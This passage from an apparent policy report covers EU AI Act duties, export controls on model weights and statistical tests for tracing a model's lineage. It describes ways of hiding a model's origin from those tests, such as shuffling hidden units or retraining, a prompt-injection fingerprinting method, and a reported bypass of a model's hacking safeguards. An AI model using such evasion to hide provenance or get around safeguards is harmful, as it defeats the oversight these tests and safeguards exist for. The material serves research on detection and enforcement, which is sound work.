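The provider has to supply the downstream documentation without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. This helps with tracking, since a company that builds a product on Larkspur should learn where the training data came from and what uses the developer considers acceptable. The company can complain to the AI Office if it doesn't get the information it is due.

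The European Commission lists training compute among the information for the AI Office but not for downstream companies. Unfortunately, a downstream company needs this figure to work out whether its own modification exceeds the legal threshold. A company that plans heavy fine-tuning should ask for the figure in its contract.

The AI Office has started to check whether providers comply, and it sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published training summaries or taken part in informal talks. The AI Office can also ask a provider to recall a model from the market, but a recall could not reach copies of open weights that people had already downloaded.

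### Becoming a provider without any training

A company can take on a provider's duties under the AI Act without changing a model's weights. The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, law enforcement, border control and critical infrastructure. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system that is not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. Freshfields gives the example of a third party that puts a chatbot into service for a specific high-risk use.

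Suppose the partner sells a coding assistant based on Larkspur, and a recruitment firm uses it to score programmers' tests and rank the applicants. This modification uses no compute, but it makes the recruitment firm the provider of a high-risk system. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft Commission guidance from May 2026 under which a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for the decision. Under the same draft, a tool that only checks job adverts for discriminatory wording is not high-risk.

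The partner could be responsible instead if it had marketed the assistant for every purpose. A system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the draft guidance, a system that its provider presents as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses. The partner should therefore explicitly exclude hiring and make sure its sales staff don't suggest otherwise.

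The Omnibus postponed the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Omnibus also clarified that the AI Office alone oversees a system when the same company or group developed both the system and its model. The recruitment firm didn't develop Larkspur, so it would normally answer to a national authority.

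Responsibility for the model itself can also depend on where its developer allows it to be used. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and a customer builds it into a product that it sells in the EU, the European Commission normally treats the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU, the customer becomes the provider. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models, which forbids use in the EU, looks like such an exclusion. A company that ignored it would breach the licence and have to document training it had never seen. Meta's Llama 4 licence is less clear, because it excludes companies based in the EU but lets Europeans use products that contain the models.

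### Use restrictions and the open-source exemption

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The developer can't charge for any of this, although it may sell optional services such as support. Models with systemic risk don't qualify even if they meet these conditions.

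A gated download can still qualify if the checks on applicants are reasonable security measures and don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. However, the European Commission treats collecting personal data, including through an application form, as payment unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure.

The guidelines are less consistent about use restrictions. One passage allows none except requirements to give credit and to redistribute the model under similar terms. A later passage also allows specific safety terms restricting uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that don't unfairly target particular groups.

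The table shows how these passages apply to individual terms in some existing licences. A model would still have to meet the other conditions.

| Licence term | Example | Likely effect on the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Keep notices and give credit | MIT, Apache 2.0 | None |
| Use the same licence for derivatives | Share-alike licences | None |
| Non-commercial use only | Mistral Research License | Lost |
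| Separate permission above a number of users | Llama 4 | Lost |
| Separate agreement for some commercial uses | Kimi K3 | Lost |
| Prominent credit, but only above a size limit | Kimi K2.5 | Unclear |
| Long list of forbidden uses, including medical advice | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Unclear |
| No access to computer systems without the owner's permission | Larkspur | Probably none |

Larkspur's ban has a good chance because it is narrow and addresses a serious risk. A ban on all "offensive cyber activity" would be harder to defend, since it would also stop authorised security testing. The flow-down clause adds some uncertainty because the Commission expects people to be able to release modified versions under different terms, even closed ones, and doesn't explain whether a developer can require them to keep a safety restriction.

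If Larkspur lost the exemption, its developer could still publish the model under the same licence, but would have to write the two sets of documentation and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative. A company that can afford to train Larkspur can probably afford this, and much of the information is already in its signed records. The developer therefore has little reason to drop a useful safety restriction to keep the exemption. A small laboratory might decide differently, especially if it has no staff to answer regulators.

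## Export controls on model weights

Unlike the EU's rules on who has to document a model, export controls can stop someone from sending the model's weights to another country. They require companies to get government permission, called a licence, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. This licence is unrelated to the copyright licence that comes with a model.

Larkspur's own terms may not bind people who never agreed to them, but export controls apply to the item itself, whoever holds it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. An item subject to these rules remains subject to them when it changes hands abroad. A foreign company that passes it on without permission can face US penalties even if it never signed a contract.

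The table shows the main kinds of transfer, assuming Larkspur's developer is American, the weights are still private, and the US has decided to control them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the US | The developer sends the weights to a partner in Germany |
| Re-export | Sending it from one foreign country to another | The German partner sends a copy to Brazil |
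| In-country transfer | Changing its user or use within a foreign country | The German partner gives a copy to another German company |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the US | The developer gives the weights to a Canadian engineer in Boston |

A foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. US law treats a deemed export as a shipment to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

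### The January 2025 rule

The Biden administration introduced the first US control written specifically for model weights in January 2025, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a new category of controlled technology, ECCN 4E091, for weights whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations. Later training counted towards the total, so a developer that used 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 6 × 10²⁴ to fine-tune it would have crossed the threshold.

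Sending these weights to any country required a licence. BIS would normally refuse one outside a short list of allies, though companies based in the allied countries could often use an exception. The rule also covered weights that somebody had trained, fine-tuned or quantized abroad on equipment subject to US export law. Mondaq describes three exclusions:

- **Published weights:** the rule did not control weights that a developer had already published.
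- **Private models built on published weights:** these stayed outside the rule if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.
- **Private models smaller than the largest published one:** BIS compared models by the number of operations used to train them.

Without the second exclusion, a bank's private fine-tune of a published model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have been a controlled item, because the base model's training counted towards its total. With the exclusion, the bank could add about 2 × 10²⁵ operations before its version became controlled, which is more than 50,000 times what Larkspur's partner used for its fine-tuning.

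The third exclusion raised the threshold whenever somebody published a larger model. It makes sense to stop restricting a private model if foreign rivals can download something equally powerful, but training compute is a rough measure of how powerful a model is. Training Larkspur took only a thirty-seventh of the 10²⁶ threshold, so the rule would not have covered it, however good it was at hacking.

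The exclusions also meant that a developer needed permission to give its weights to a single company in India but could publish them for anyone to download without permission. Controlling a file that is already public would achieve little, but the rule gave developers no reason to choose the more cautious release.

When BIS issued the rule, it believed no existing model met the criteria. It never enforced the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it, but National Law Review points out that the rescission amounted to a press release and an instruction not to enforce. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and the government could have started enforcing it without notice.

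### What the November 2026 rule controls

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed ECCN 4E091 and the extension to weights trained abroad.

The November rule controls advanced chips and the computing power that data centres sell. A company needs a licence to send these chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate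 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Data centres that already have the chips also need permission to start selling this much computing power to those customers. With some exceptions, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

The limit constrains the training of very large models much more than the training of models like Larkspur. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but they could train another Larkspur in about 104 days.

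Chip controls can also carry conditions on weights. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. One condition required cloud companies receiving the chips to promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them.

### The order against Anthropic

BIS can also privately notify a company in writing that it now needs a licence for a particular item. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic about the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

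Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June as a public version of its Mythos model, with added safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told reporters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to teiss. In a letter on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model. The letter, as quoted by News Times (2026), covers every destination and any "foreign person", wherever located.

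The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for all customers, including Americans.

Lutnick's letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials seemed worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known. It argued that other public models could find them without any bypass, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, but the government published no evidence that outsiders could compare with the company's account.

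Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, lifting the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

The department withdrew the order around 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. A weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026) lists the withdrawal in its 6 July issue. National Law Review reported later in July that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions. It is unclear whether the government still required that limit or Anthropic had chosen to keep it.

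### Is using a hosted model an export?

Anthropic had kept the weights of both models, and its customers sent prompts and received answers. The order therefore depended on treating access to a hosted model as an export of the model.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is a considerable stretch. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't enough. Giving a foreign employee the weights is probably a release, but a customer who only asks Fable questions never sees its weights, architecture or code.

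BIS had also taken a narrower view of its powers before. Mondaq cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules if the customer received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought BIS didn't already have it.

The government's best argument may be distillation. If a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable's answers, access to those answers gives away some of what the weights contain. But under the export rules, giving a foreign person in the US a program's object code, the version a computer runs, isn't a deemed export, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also takes a lot of work and produces an imperfect copy.

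Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answer could instead be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This avoids the problem of release, since the customer clearly receives the answer. However, the June order covered whole models and didn't identify any such answers.

The order's scope was also hard to reconcile with its legal basis. Lutnick cited two provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but he applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

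These objections are much weaker when a developer hands over the weights. If the US restricted a private version of Larkspur, sending its weights to a foreign partner would be an export in the ordinary sense.

### China's October 2026 draft

A month before the US removed its control on weights, China proposed one. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. Exporters would need a licence for the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

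- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Public evaluations place it in the world's top ten, which could be for overall performance, a specialised skill or even how often people use it.

The core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints, source code and training methods. ChinaTalk (2026) found that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10²⁶ operations, but four had reached 2 trillion parameters. Chinese developers often build models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves computing power. The parameter test covers these models, though a developer could avoid it by keeping a model just under 2 trillion parameters.

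Larkspur has only 30 billion parameters, but a Chinese version might still need a licence if it ranked in the top ten for security work. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would also restrict AI technology for finding software flaws if the technology exceeds certain thresholds. It would ban exports of some AI technology for generating malicious code if the technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems.

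How a developer supplies the model abroad makes a large difference under the draft:

| Method | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Access through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open release of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Private delivery of a restricted model's weights | Ordinary licence |

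A ministry spokesperson said that open-source technology would receive immediate clearance once the developer filed for it. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) quotes an analyst who thought it was unclear how this would work in practice. Even if licences were automatic, the government would learn about a release beforehand, and officials could later make approval harder to get.

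The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised list is in force, companies must register exports of the 40 technologies in advance, including exports already under way. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) gives licensing model weights for use abroad as an example of what companies must register. Registration is separate from permission to export. It is less clear whether posting weights on a public website must be registered, and Akin considered the scope of the duty to register unsettled in late November.

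The consultation closed on 15 November. On 20 November, Akin still described the changes to the list as a proposal, and the ministries do not appear to have announced a final version by early December.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was an early test of whether the announcement would stop a large open release. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was well over the proposed limit. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot had promised to publish the weights on 4 November. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), they were on Hugging Face by the afternoon of 5 November in China, when it was still 4 November in California. It is unclear whether Moonshot registered the release first.

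Other developers have been more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' offensive hacking abilities before release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 64% on an independent cybersecurity index, up from 41% for K3, so the company evidently left much of the model's security skill intact.

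### After publication

Export controls depend on identifying who is sending what to whom. A developer that sends weights to ten partners can check each partner, apply for licences and keep records. Nobody can do this for anonymous downloads, and officials can't inspect downloaded copies at a border.

The law also has much less authority over weights once they are published. US export rules generally exclude published technology and software, partly to protect free access to information, and China's draft excludes weights that are already public. A government that repealed such an exclusion would still have to find the copies and persuade other countries to act against the people who held them.

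Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. Existing and proposed rules suggest three: developers before they publish, suppliers of advanced chips, and data centres that rent out computing power.

The last two are useful mainly against large operations. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). Few people own a machine that can run it, but the 4-bit weights would fit in the memory of 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, far below the November rule's limit of about 750 chips. A 4-bit copy of Larkspur, at about 18 gigabytes, would fit on one good graphics card.

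A government can still control private models made from public weights. If Larkspur's partner keeps its fine-tuned version secret, that version is not published technology, and an export rule could cover it. The partner's changes would have to be valuable enough to justify the restriction, since anyone abroad can start from the same public weights.

### Are the controls worth having?

The case for controls is strongest before a developer publishes a dangerous model, because no government can recall it afterwards. Published models also pose a real risk. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

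The Fable order shows how much a control can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Security teams lost access along with everyone else, although Anthropic argued that defenders use the skill in question every day. At a summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer if the US could switch off their models "from one day to the next".

Customers who worry about losing access to US models can move to Chinese open-weight models, which the US government cannot turn off. National Law Review reports that Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter in mid-2026. A US control that pushes more customers towards Chinese models would reduce American influence over how people use AI, and might not reduce the danger if those models are equally capable.

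Much of this criticism concerns how the government used its power. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Mondaq suggests that BIS could publish a control with technical criteria, so that every developer would know which models it covers. That would be fairer than a private letter, but the criteria would have to measure what a model can do, not only the computing power used to train it.

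## Testing whether one model descends from another

Nobody can enforce a licence or an export rule against Nightjar without showing that it contains Larkspur's weights. The stranger left Larkspur out of Nightjar's records. If Larkspur's developer planted no fingerprint before release, it has to rely on traces that ordinary training leaves in the weights. A lineage test measures these traces and calculates whether chance could explain them.

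### P-values, false alarms and detection

A lineage test checks whether the evidence contradicts the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the two models come from independent training runs. The tester calculates a similarity score for the pair, then works out the p-value, the probability that independent models would score at least as high by chance. A p-value of 0.001 means that independent models would score that high about once in 1,000 comparisons.

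A p-value of 0.001 means that if two models were independent, the test would give a result at least this extreme one time in 1,000. It doesn't mean there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that these two models are independent, because that chance also depends on how likely a connection was before the test. A high p-value doesn't show that two models are independent, since the tester may have collected too little evidence.

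The tester sets a threshold and flags every pair of models that scores above it. The false-alarm rate is the share of unrelated pairs that the test flags, and the detection rate is the share of true descendants that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. Researchers often summarize a test's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

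A positive result also does not establish the direction of descent. Nightjar could descend from Larkspur, Larkspur from Nightjar, or both from a third model. Larkspur's developer needs dated evidence, such as an entry in a public signing log, to show which came first.

### Traces of the random starting point

A developer starts training a model from random weights. Training improves them step by step, but many different sets of weights work equally well. For example, the hidden units in a layer, each of which computes one intermediate number, can be put in any order without changing the model's answers. Two runs that start from different random weights therefore produce different arrangements, even if they use the same data and the models end up equally capable. Fine-tuning starts from the arrangement in an already trained model and usually changes it only slightly.

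Unrelated weight matrices rarely look alike by chance because they are so large. If two lists each contain n random numbers, their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction, is typically around 1/√n. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is about 0.0002. A similarity of 0.05 between unrelated models would therefore be extremely unlikely, provided that only shared ancestry makes models alike.

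*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) offers a way to calculate exact p-values whatever data the two models learned from. In outline, it works like this:

1. Measure the similarity between the two models' weights, or between their activations, the intermediate numbers they compute while processing text.
2. Make an altered copy of one model that its training was equally likely to produce. Shuffling hidden units can do this, because their random starting values have no preferred order.
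3. Measure the similarity between the altered copy and the other model.
4. Repeat this for m copies and count the number, c, that score at least as high as the original.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + c) / (m + 1).

Suppose the tester makes 999 copies and none of them reaches the original's score. If the models were independent, the original would be no more likely than any copy to score highest, so its chance of coming first out of 1,000 would be 0.001, which is the p-value.

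The tests correctly identified every related pair among all 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models. They still worked when one model had been fine-tuned at length. But the exact p-values depend on assumptions about the models' architecture and training, which someone hiding a model's origin may deliberately violate.

The simplest way to hide a model's origin is to shuffle its hidden units before uploading it. The model's answers stay the same, but comparing the weights position by position no longer works. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) gets around this by multiplying pairs of matrices so that the shuffling cancels out.

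Most language models consist of blocks that each read a list of d numbers, calculate a correction and add it to the list. In the simplest design, a matrix W₁ turns the list into hidden units and a matrix W₂ turns those back into d numbers. The test first multiplies the two:

M = W₂W₁.

Shuffling the hidden units with a permutation matrix P doesn't change the product M = W₂W₁, because (W₂Pᵀ)(PW₁) = W₂W₁. In some designs, people can also disguise a model by scaling the hidden units up or down, but the scaling cancels in the same way.

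M can't be compared directly, because training creates a similar pattern along its diagonal even in unrelated models. The test removes this shared part:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In small GPT-2 models, this step cut the similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

Finally, the test flattens each R into a vector, scales it to unit length, and finds the best match between the blocks of the two models. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity of the matched blocks. Identical models score 1, and unrelated models score close to 0.

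| Model tested | Reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized copies | Small GPT-2 models | 0.999 on average |
| Copies with a merged adapter | Small GPT-2 models | 0.998 on average |
| Fine-tuned copies | Small GPT-2 models | 0.980 on average |
| Copies with 30–70% of weights pruned | Small GPT-2 models | 0.937 on average |
| CodeLlama, which Meta trained much further on code | Llama 2 7B | 0.336 |
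| Distilled students | Small GPT-2 models | 0.002 on average |
| Independent models | Small GPT-2 models | 0.003 on average |
| Seven independent models with the same layout | Llama 2 7B | 0.0004 at most |

Thakur and Khoury trained the GPT-2 models, which had about 30 million weights each, and took the larger models from public releases. They also shuffled hidden units in public fine-tuned versions of four larger models. The shuffling removed more than 93% of the signal from an ordinary weight comparison but left their score practically unchanged.

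CodeLlama's score of 0.336 is well above the highest unrelated score, but the resulting p-value is weak. With seven unrelated models for comparison, the lowest p-value this method can produce is 1/(7 + 1), or 12.5%. Supporting a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 this way would require 9,999 independently trained models with Llama 2's layout. The shuffling method doesn't need these models because it creates its own comparisons.

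Someone who knows the test might also remove the signature through training. In an attack on a small network that wasn't a language model, lowering the score to the threshold reduced performance by about 1.5%, and lowering it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. Thakur and Khoury don't claim that the loss would be similar for other attacks or architectures.

### Traces of the training order

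Nightjar's weights are public, but if a company secretly runs a Larkspur derivative as an online service, outsiders see only the model's answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues test such a service with passages from the original model's training data. Developers normally shuffle this data, and a model retains passages from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. An unrelated model may have learned from the same passages, but how well it retains each one should not depend on the random order used to train the original.

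The tester picks n training passages and notes each one's position in the original training run. The suspect model then supplies the probability that it assigns to each passage. The test statistic is

ρ(log μ(xᵢ), tᵢ),

where μ(xᵢ) is the suspect model's probability for passage xᵢ, and tᵢ is the passage's position. The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts both lists and measures how closely the two rankings agree. If the models are independent, ρ should be close to zero, and the quantity

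t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

follows a known distribution that gives the p-value directly. The tester doesn't need a collection of unrelated models to set the threshold.

Even when a model is tested on its own data, the correlation is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the tester needs many passages. If the correlation ρ is 0.01, a test with 10,000 passages gives a t of about 1 and a p-value of 0.16, which is too weak to be convincing. With 1 million passages, t is about 10 and the p-value is roughly 8 × 10⁻²⁴. At 64 tokens per passage, the larger test takes 64 million tokens, which would cost $64 at an assumed price of $1 per million.

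Some passages are easier to predict than others whatever their position, which adds noise. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduced this noise by comparing the suspect model's probabilities with those of a model known to be independent, which cut the number of queries roughly tenfold. If a service returns only text, the tester can estimate the probabilities from its answers, and even one query per estimate was enough to produce low p-values.

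The researchers tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models with public training data. They used 100,000 tokens for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the Pythia models that gave weak results had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so whoever fine-tuned them had escaped detection by damaging the models.

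The test also exposed an error in Pythia's documentation. One widely used version was supposedly trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but the test matched it to the training order of the original dataset (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

It is harder to identify a model only from text that somebody has posted, without querying the model. One approach counts short phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another approach, which can work with a few hundred tokens, is to retrain the last part of the original model several times with the data in a new order, then check whether the text fits the original better than the retrained versions. But for Larkspur, each repeat of the last 1% of training would take about 2.7 × 10²² operations, 75 times as many as the partner's entire fine-tuning.

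All these tests require the developer to have kept a record of the training order. Outsiders also need to be sure that the developer didn't invent an order afterwards to fit the suspect model. Larkspur's developer could reassure them by publishing a hash of the order before releasing the model. It could also disclose the order of one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others could check the result without seeing the rest.

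A low p-value shows that the suspect model is connected to the training run, but not that somebody copied the weights. A model trained on the original model's answers is also connected to the run, so this test alone can't rule out distillation.

### Comparing answers

A researcher who doesn't know the training order can still compare how two models answer the same questions. Teachers suspect copying when two pupils make the same unusual mistakes, and *STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies this idea to models. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and selects those that the original model consistently and confidently gets wrong. It then drops questions on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake, and keeps the best 40.

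The suspect model answers each question four times with the options in different positions, giving 160 answers. The score is the share of those answers that match the original model's choices. Preparing the questions takes about 4.5 minutes, and checking a suspect model takes 38 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues compared 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test detected 87.8% of the related pairs. That rate means about seven false alarms among the 672 unrelated pairs, so the experiment is far too small to establish a rate of 1 in 10,000. The researchers also didn't check whether the test works when a company recognises the questions and changes its model's answers.

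Hu and colleagues use prompt injection, which is text written to make a model do something other than its normal task. They choose two words at random and adjust a prompt until the original model only just favours the first as its next word. Unrelated models will often favour the second. The fingerprint is a set of about 300 such prompts, which take around 60 hours to prepare on one graphics processor. If the suspect service reveals its word probabilities, checking it takes 14 seconds. Otherwise, the tester has to send each prompt 100 times, and the 30,000 queries take 28 minutes.

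In their own tests on about 700 modified models, Hu and colleagues detected 81–98% of descendants from text answers alone, with a false alarm rate of at most 1.5%. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same method on their own set of models, its AUC was 0.516, barely better than chance.

Part of the difference comes from formatting. Zhang and colleagues often prepared a fingerprint with plain text and then sent it to a chat model, which wraps each question in extra markers. With plain text on both sides, the AUC of an older method that counts matching next words rose from 0.556 to 0.988, slightly above their own method's 0.965. But a developer investigating somebody else's chat service can't choose its formatting, so a test that works only with plain text is of little use there.

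*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives each model 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and records its 20 most likely next tokens for each. Two models' similarity on a prompt is the number of tokens on both their lists divided by the number on either. Among 32 models, the AUC was 0.90 using final outputs and 0.87 using only the top five tokens. The researchers recommend the method for finding candidates to investigate, not as proof.

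To find which of many possible parents a model came from, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, compare its answers with those of every candidate. If the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, they count it as a likely source and repeat the test on the rest until no candidate stands out. In one experiment with two true sources among 50 candidates, the method found both in 96% of cases and named 2.1 models on average.

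The method's null hypothesis is that all candidates are equally distant from the suspect. A candidate can be closer than the others because it shares training data with the suspect, even if neither descends from the other. The method's 95% guarantee applies only to missing a true source, so the chance of accusing an innocent developer can exceed 5%.

Qiu and colleagues propose using a high p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score". Unrelated models averaged above 0.85, and derived models scored close to zero. The score could help a company decide which models to investigate first. But a single high p-value can't prove independence, and the true parent may not be among the candidates.

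| Method | What the tester needs from the suspect | Cost of a check | Result in the inventors' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Independence Tests for Language Models* | Weights | Calculations on both models | Found every related pair among 210 |
| Thakur and Khoury | Weights with the same layout | 5 milliseconds for small GPT-2 models | Perfect separation of 45 small-model pairs |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Probabilities, or answers from which to estimate them | 100,000 to 5 million tokens for most models | p-value of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six fine-tuned models |
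| Zhang and colleagues | Text answers | 160 answers | 87.8% detection with 1% false alarms |
| Hu and colleagues | Text answers or probabilities | 30,000 queries, or 300 with probabilities | 81–98% detection from text, with at most 1.5% false alarms |
| Wu and colleagues | Most likely next tokens | 250 prompts | AUC of 0.90 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Text answers | 100,000 prompts for each model | Found both true sources in 96% of cases |

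Each result comes from a different set of models, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods. Most of these papers are preprints whose authors tested their own methods. The retest of the prompt-injection method is a good reason to wait for independent results before relying on any of these methods.

### Cases that confuse the tests

Shared training data is the most serious problem for tests that compare answers. Wu and colleagues examined Pythia models of different sizes that were trained on the same data but share no weights. Their average similarity was 0.48, higher than the 0.39 between three fine-tuned models and their base models. Correcting for shared vocabulary lowered these scores to 0.35 and 0.33, which still left the Pythia models slightly higher. A developer that relied on this score alone could wrongly accuse a company of copying its model when the company had only used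 the same public dataset.

Tests that use weights or training order are much less vulnerable to this, because training two models on the same data doesn't give them the same random starting weights or the same data order.

Distillation causes a different confusion. DeepSeek made several small models by training Qwen and Llama models on the answers of its large R1 model, so their weights come from Alibaba or Meta while much of their behaviour comes from DeepSeek. Wu and colleagues tried to identify the base models of five of them. The correct base was always among the top two candidates but ranked first only once. For two of the models, the top candidate was a chat version of the correct base.

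A student model trained from random initial weights looks unrelated to its teacher in a weight test. That result is correct under a rule about copied weights, but it doesn't help a developer enforce a ban on training with its model's outputs.

Long retraining weakens the evidence but doesn't necessarily erase it. CodeLlama's score fell to about a third of the maximum, still far above the scores of the unrelated models. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of an OLMo model's first pass through its data after the model had trained on 2.3 trillion more tokens, but the test needed 256 million tokens and the p-value was only just below 10⁻⁴.

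If someone adds or removes layers, Thakur and Khoury's test can't compare the models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* has a second test for such cases, which pairs up hidden units by how they respond to the same text. The test can also identify which parts two models share. That would help when a company has copied only some of a model's layers, or has merged models from different families.

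Each parent of a merged model affects the score in proportion to its contribution, so a parent that contributed little is harder to find. Testing possible parents one at a time also adds another chance of a false alarm with each test, and Qiu and colleagues found that older methods wrongly identified more and more models as parents as the list of candidates grew.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

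In July 2025, a group called the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network. The group alleged that Huawei had used upcycling, which means copying parts of an ordinary model to make several "experts" and then training the result further.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, based the claim on the attention matrices, which control how a model combines information from different tokens. Each layer has four. For each matrix, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the weights, which measures how widely they are spread. This gave four curves per model, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They then rescaled the curves and measured the correlation between models.

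The correlations between Pangu and Qwen averaged 0.927, with individual values of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973. Most other pairs among the 12 models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also tested the method on known derivatives. The curves of a Llama model hardly changed after NVIDIA fine-tuned it, and a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model still resembled its parent.

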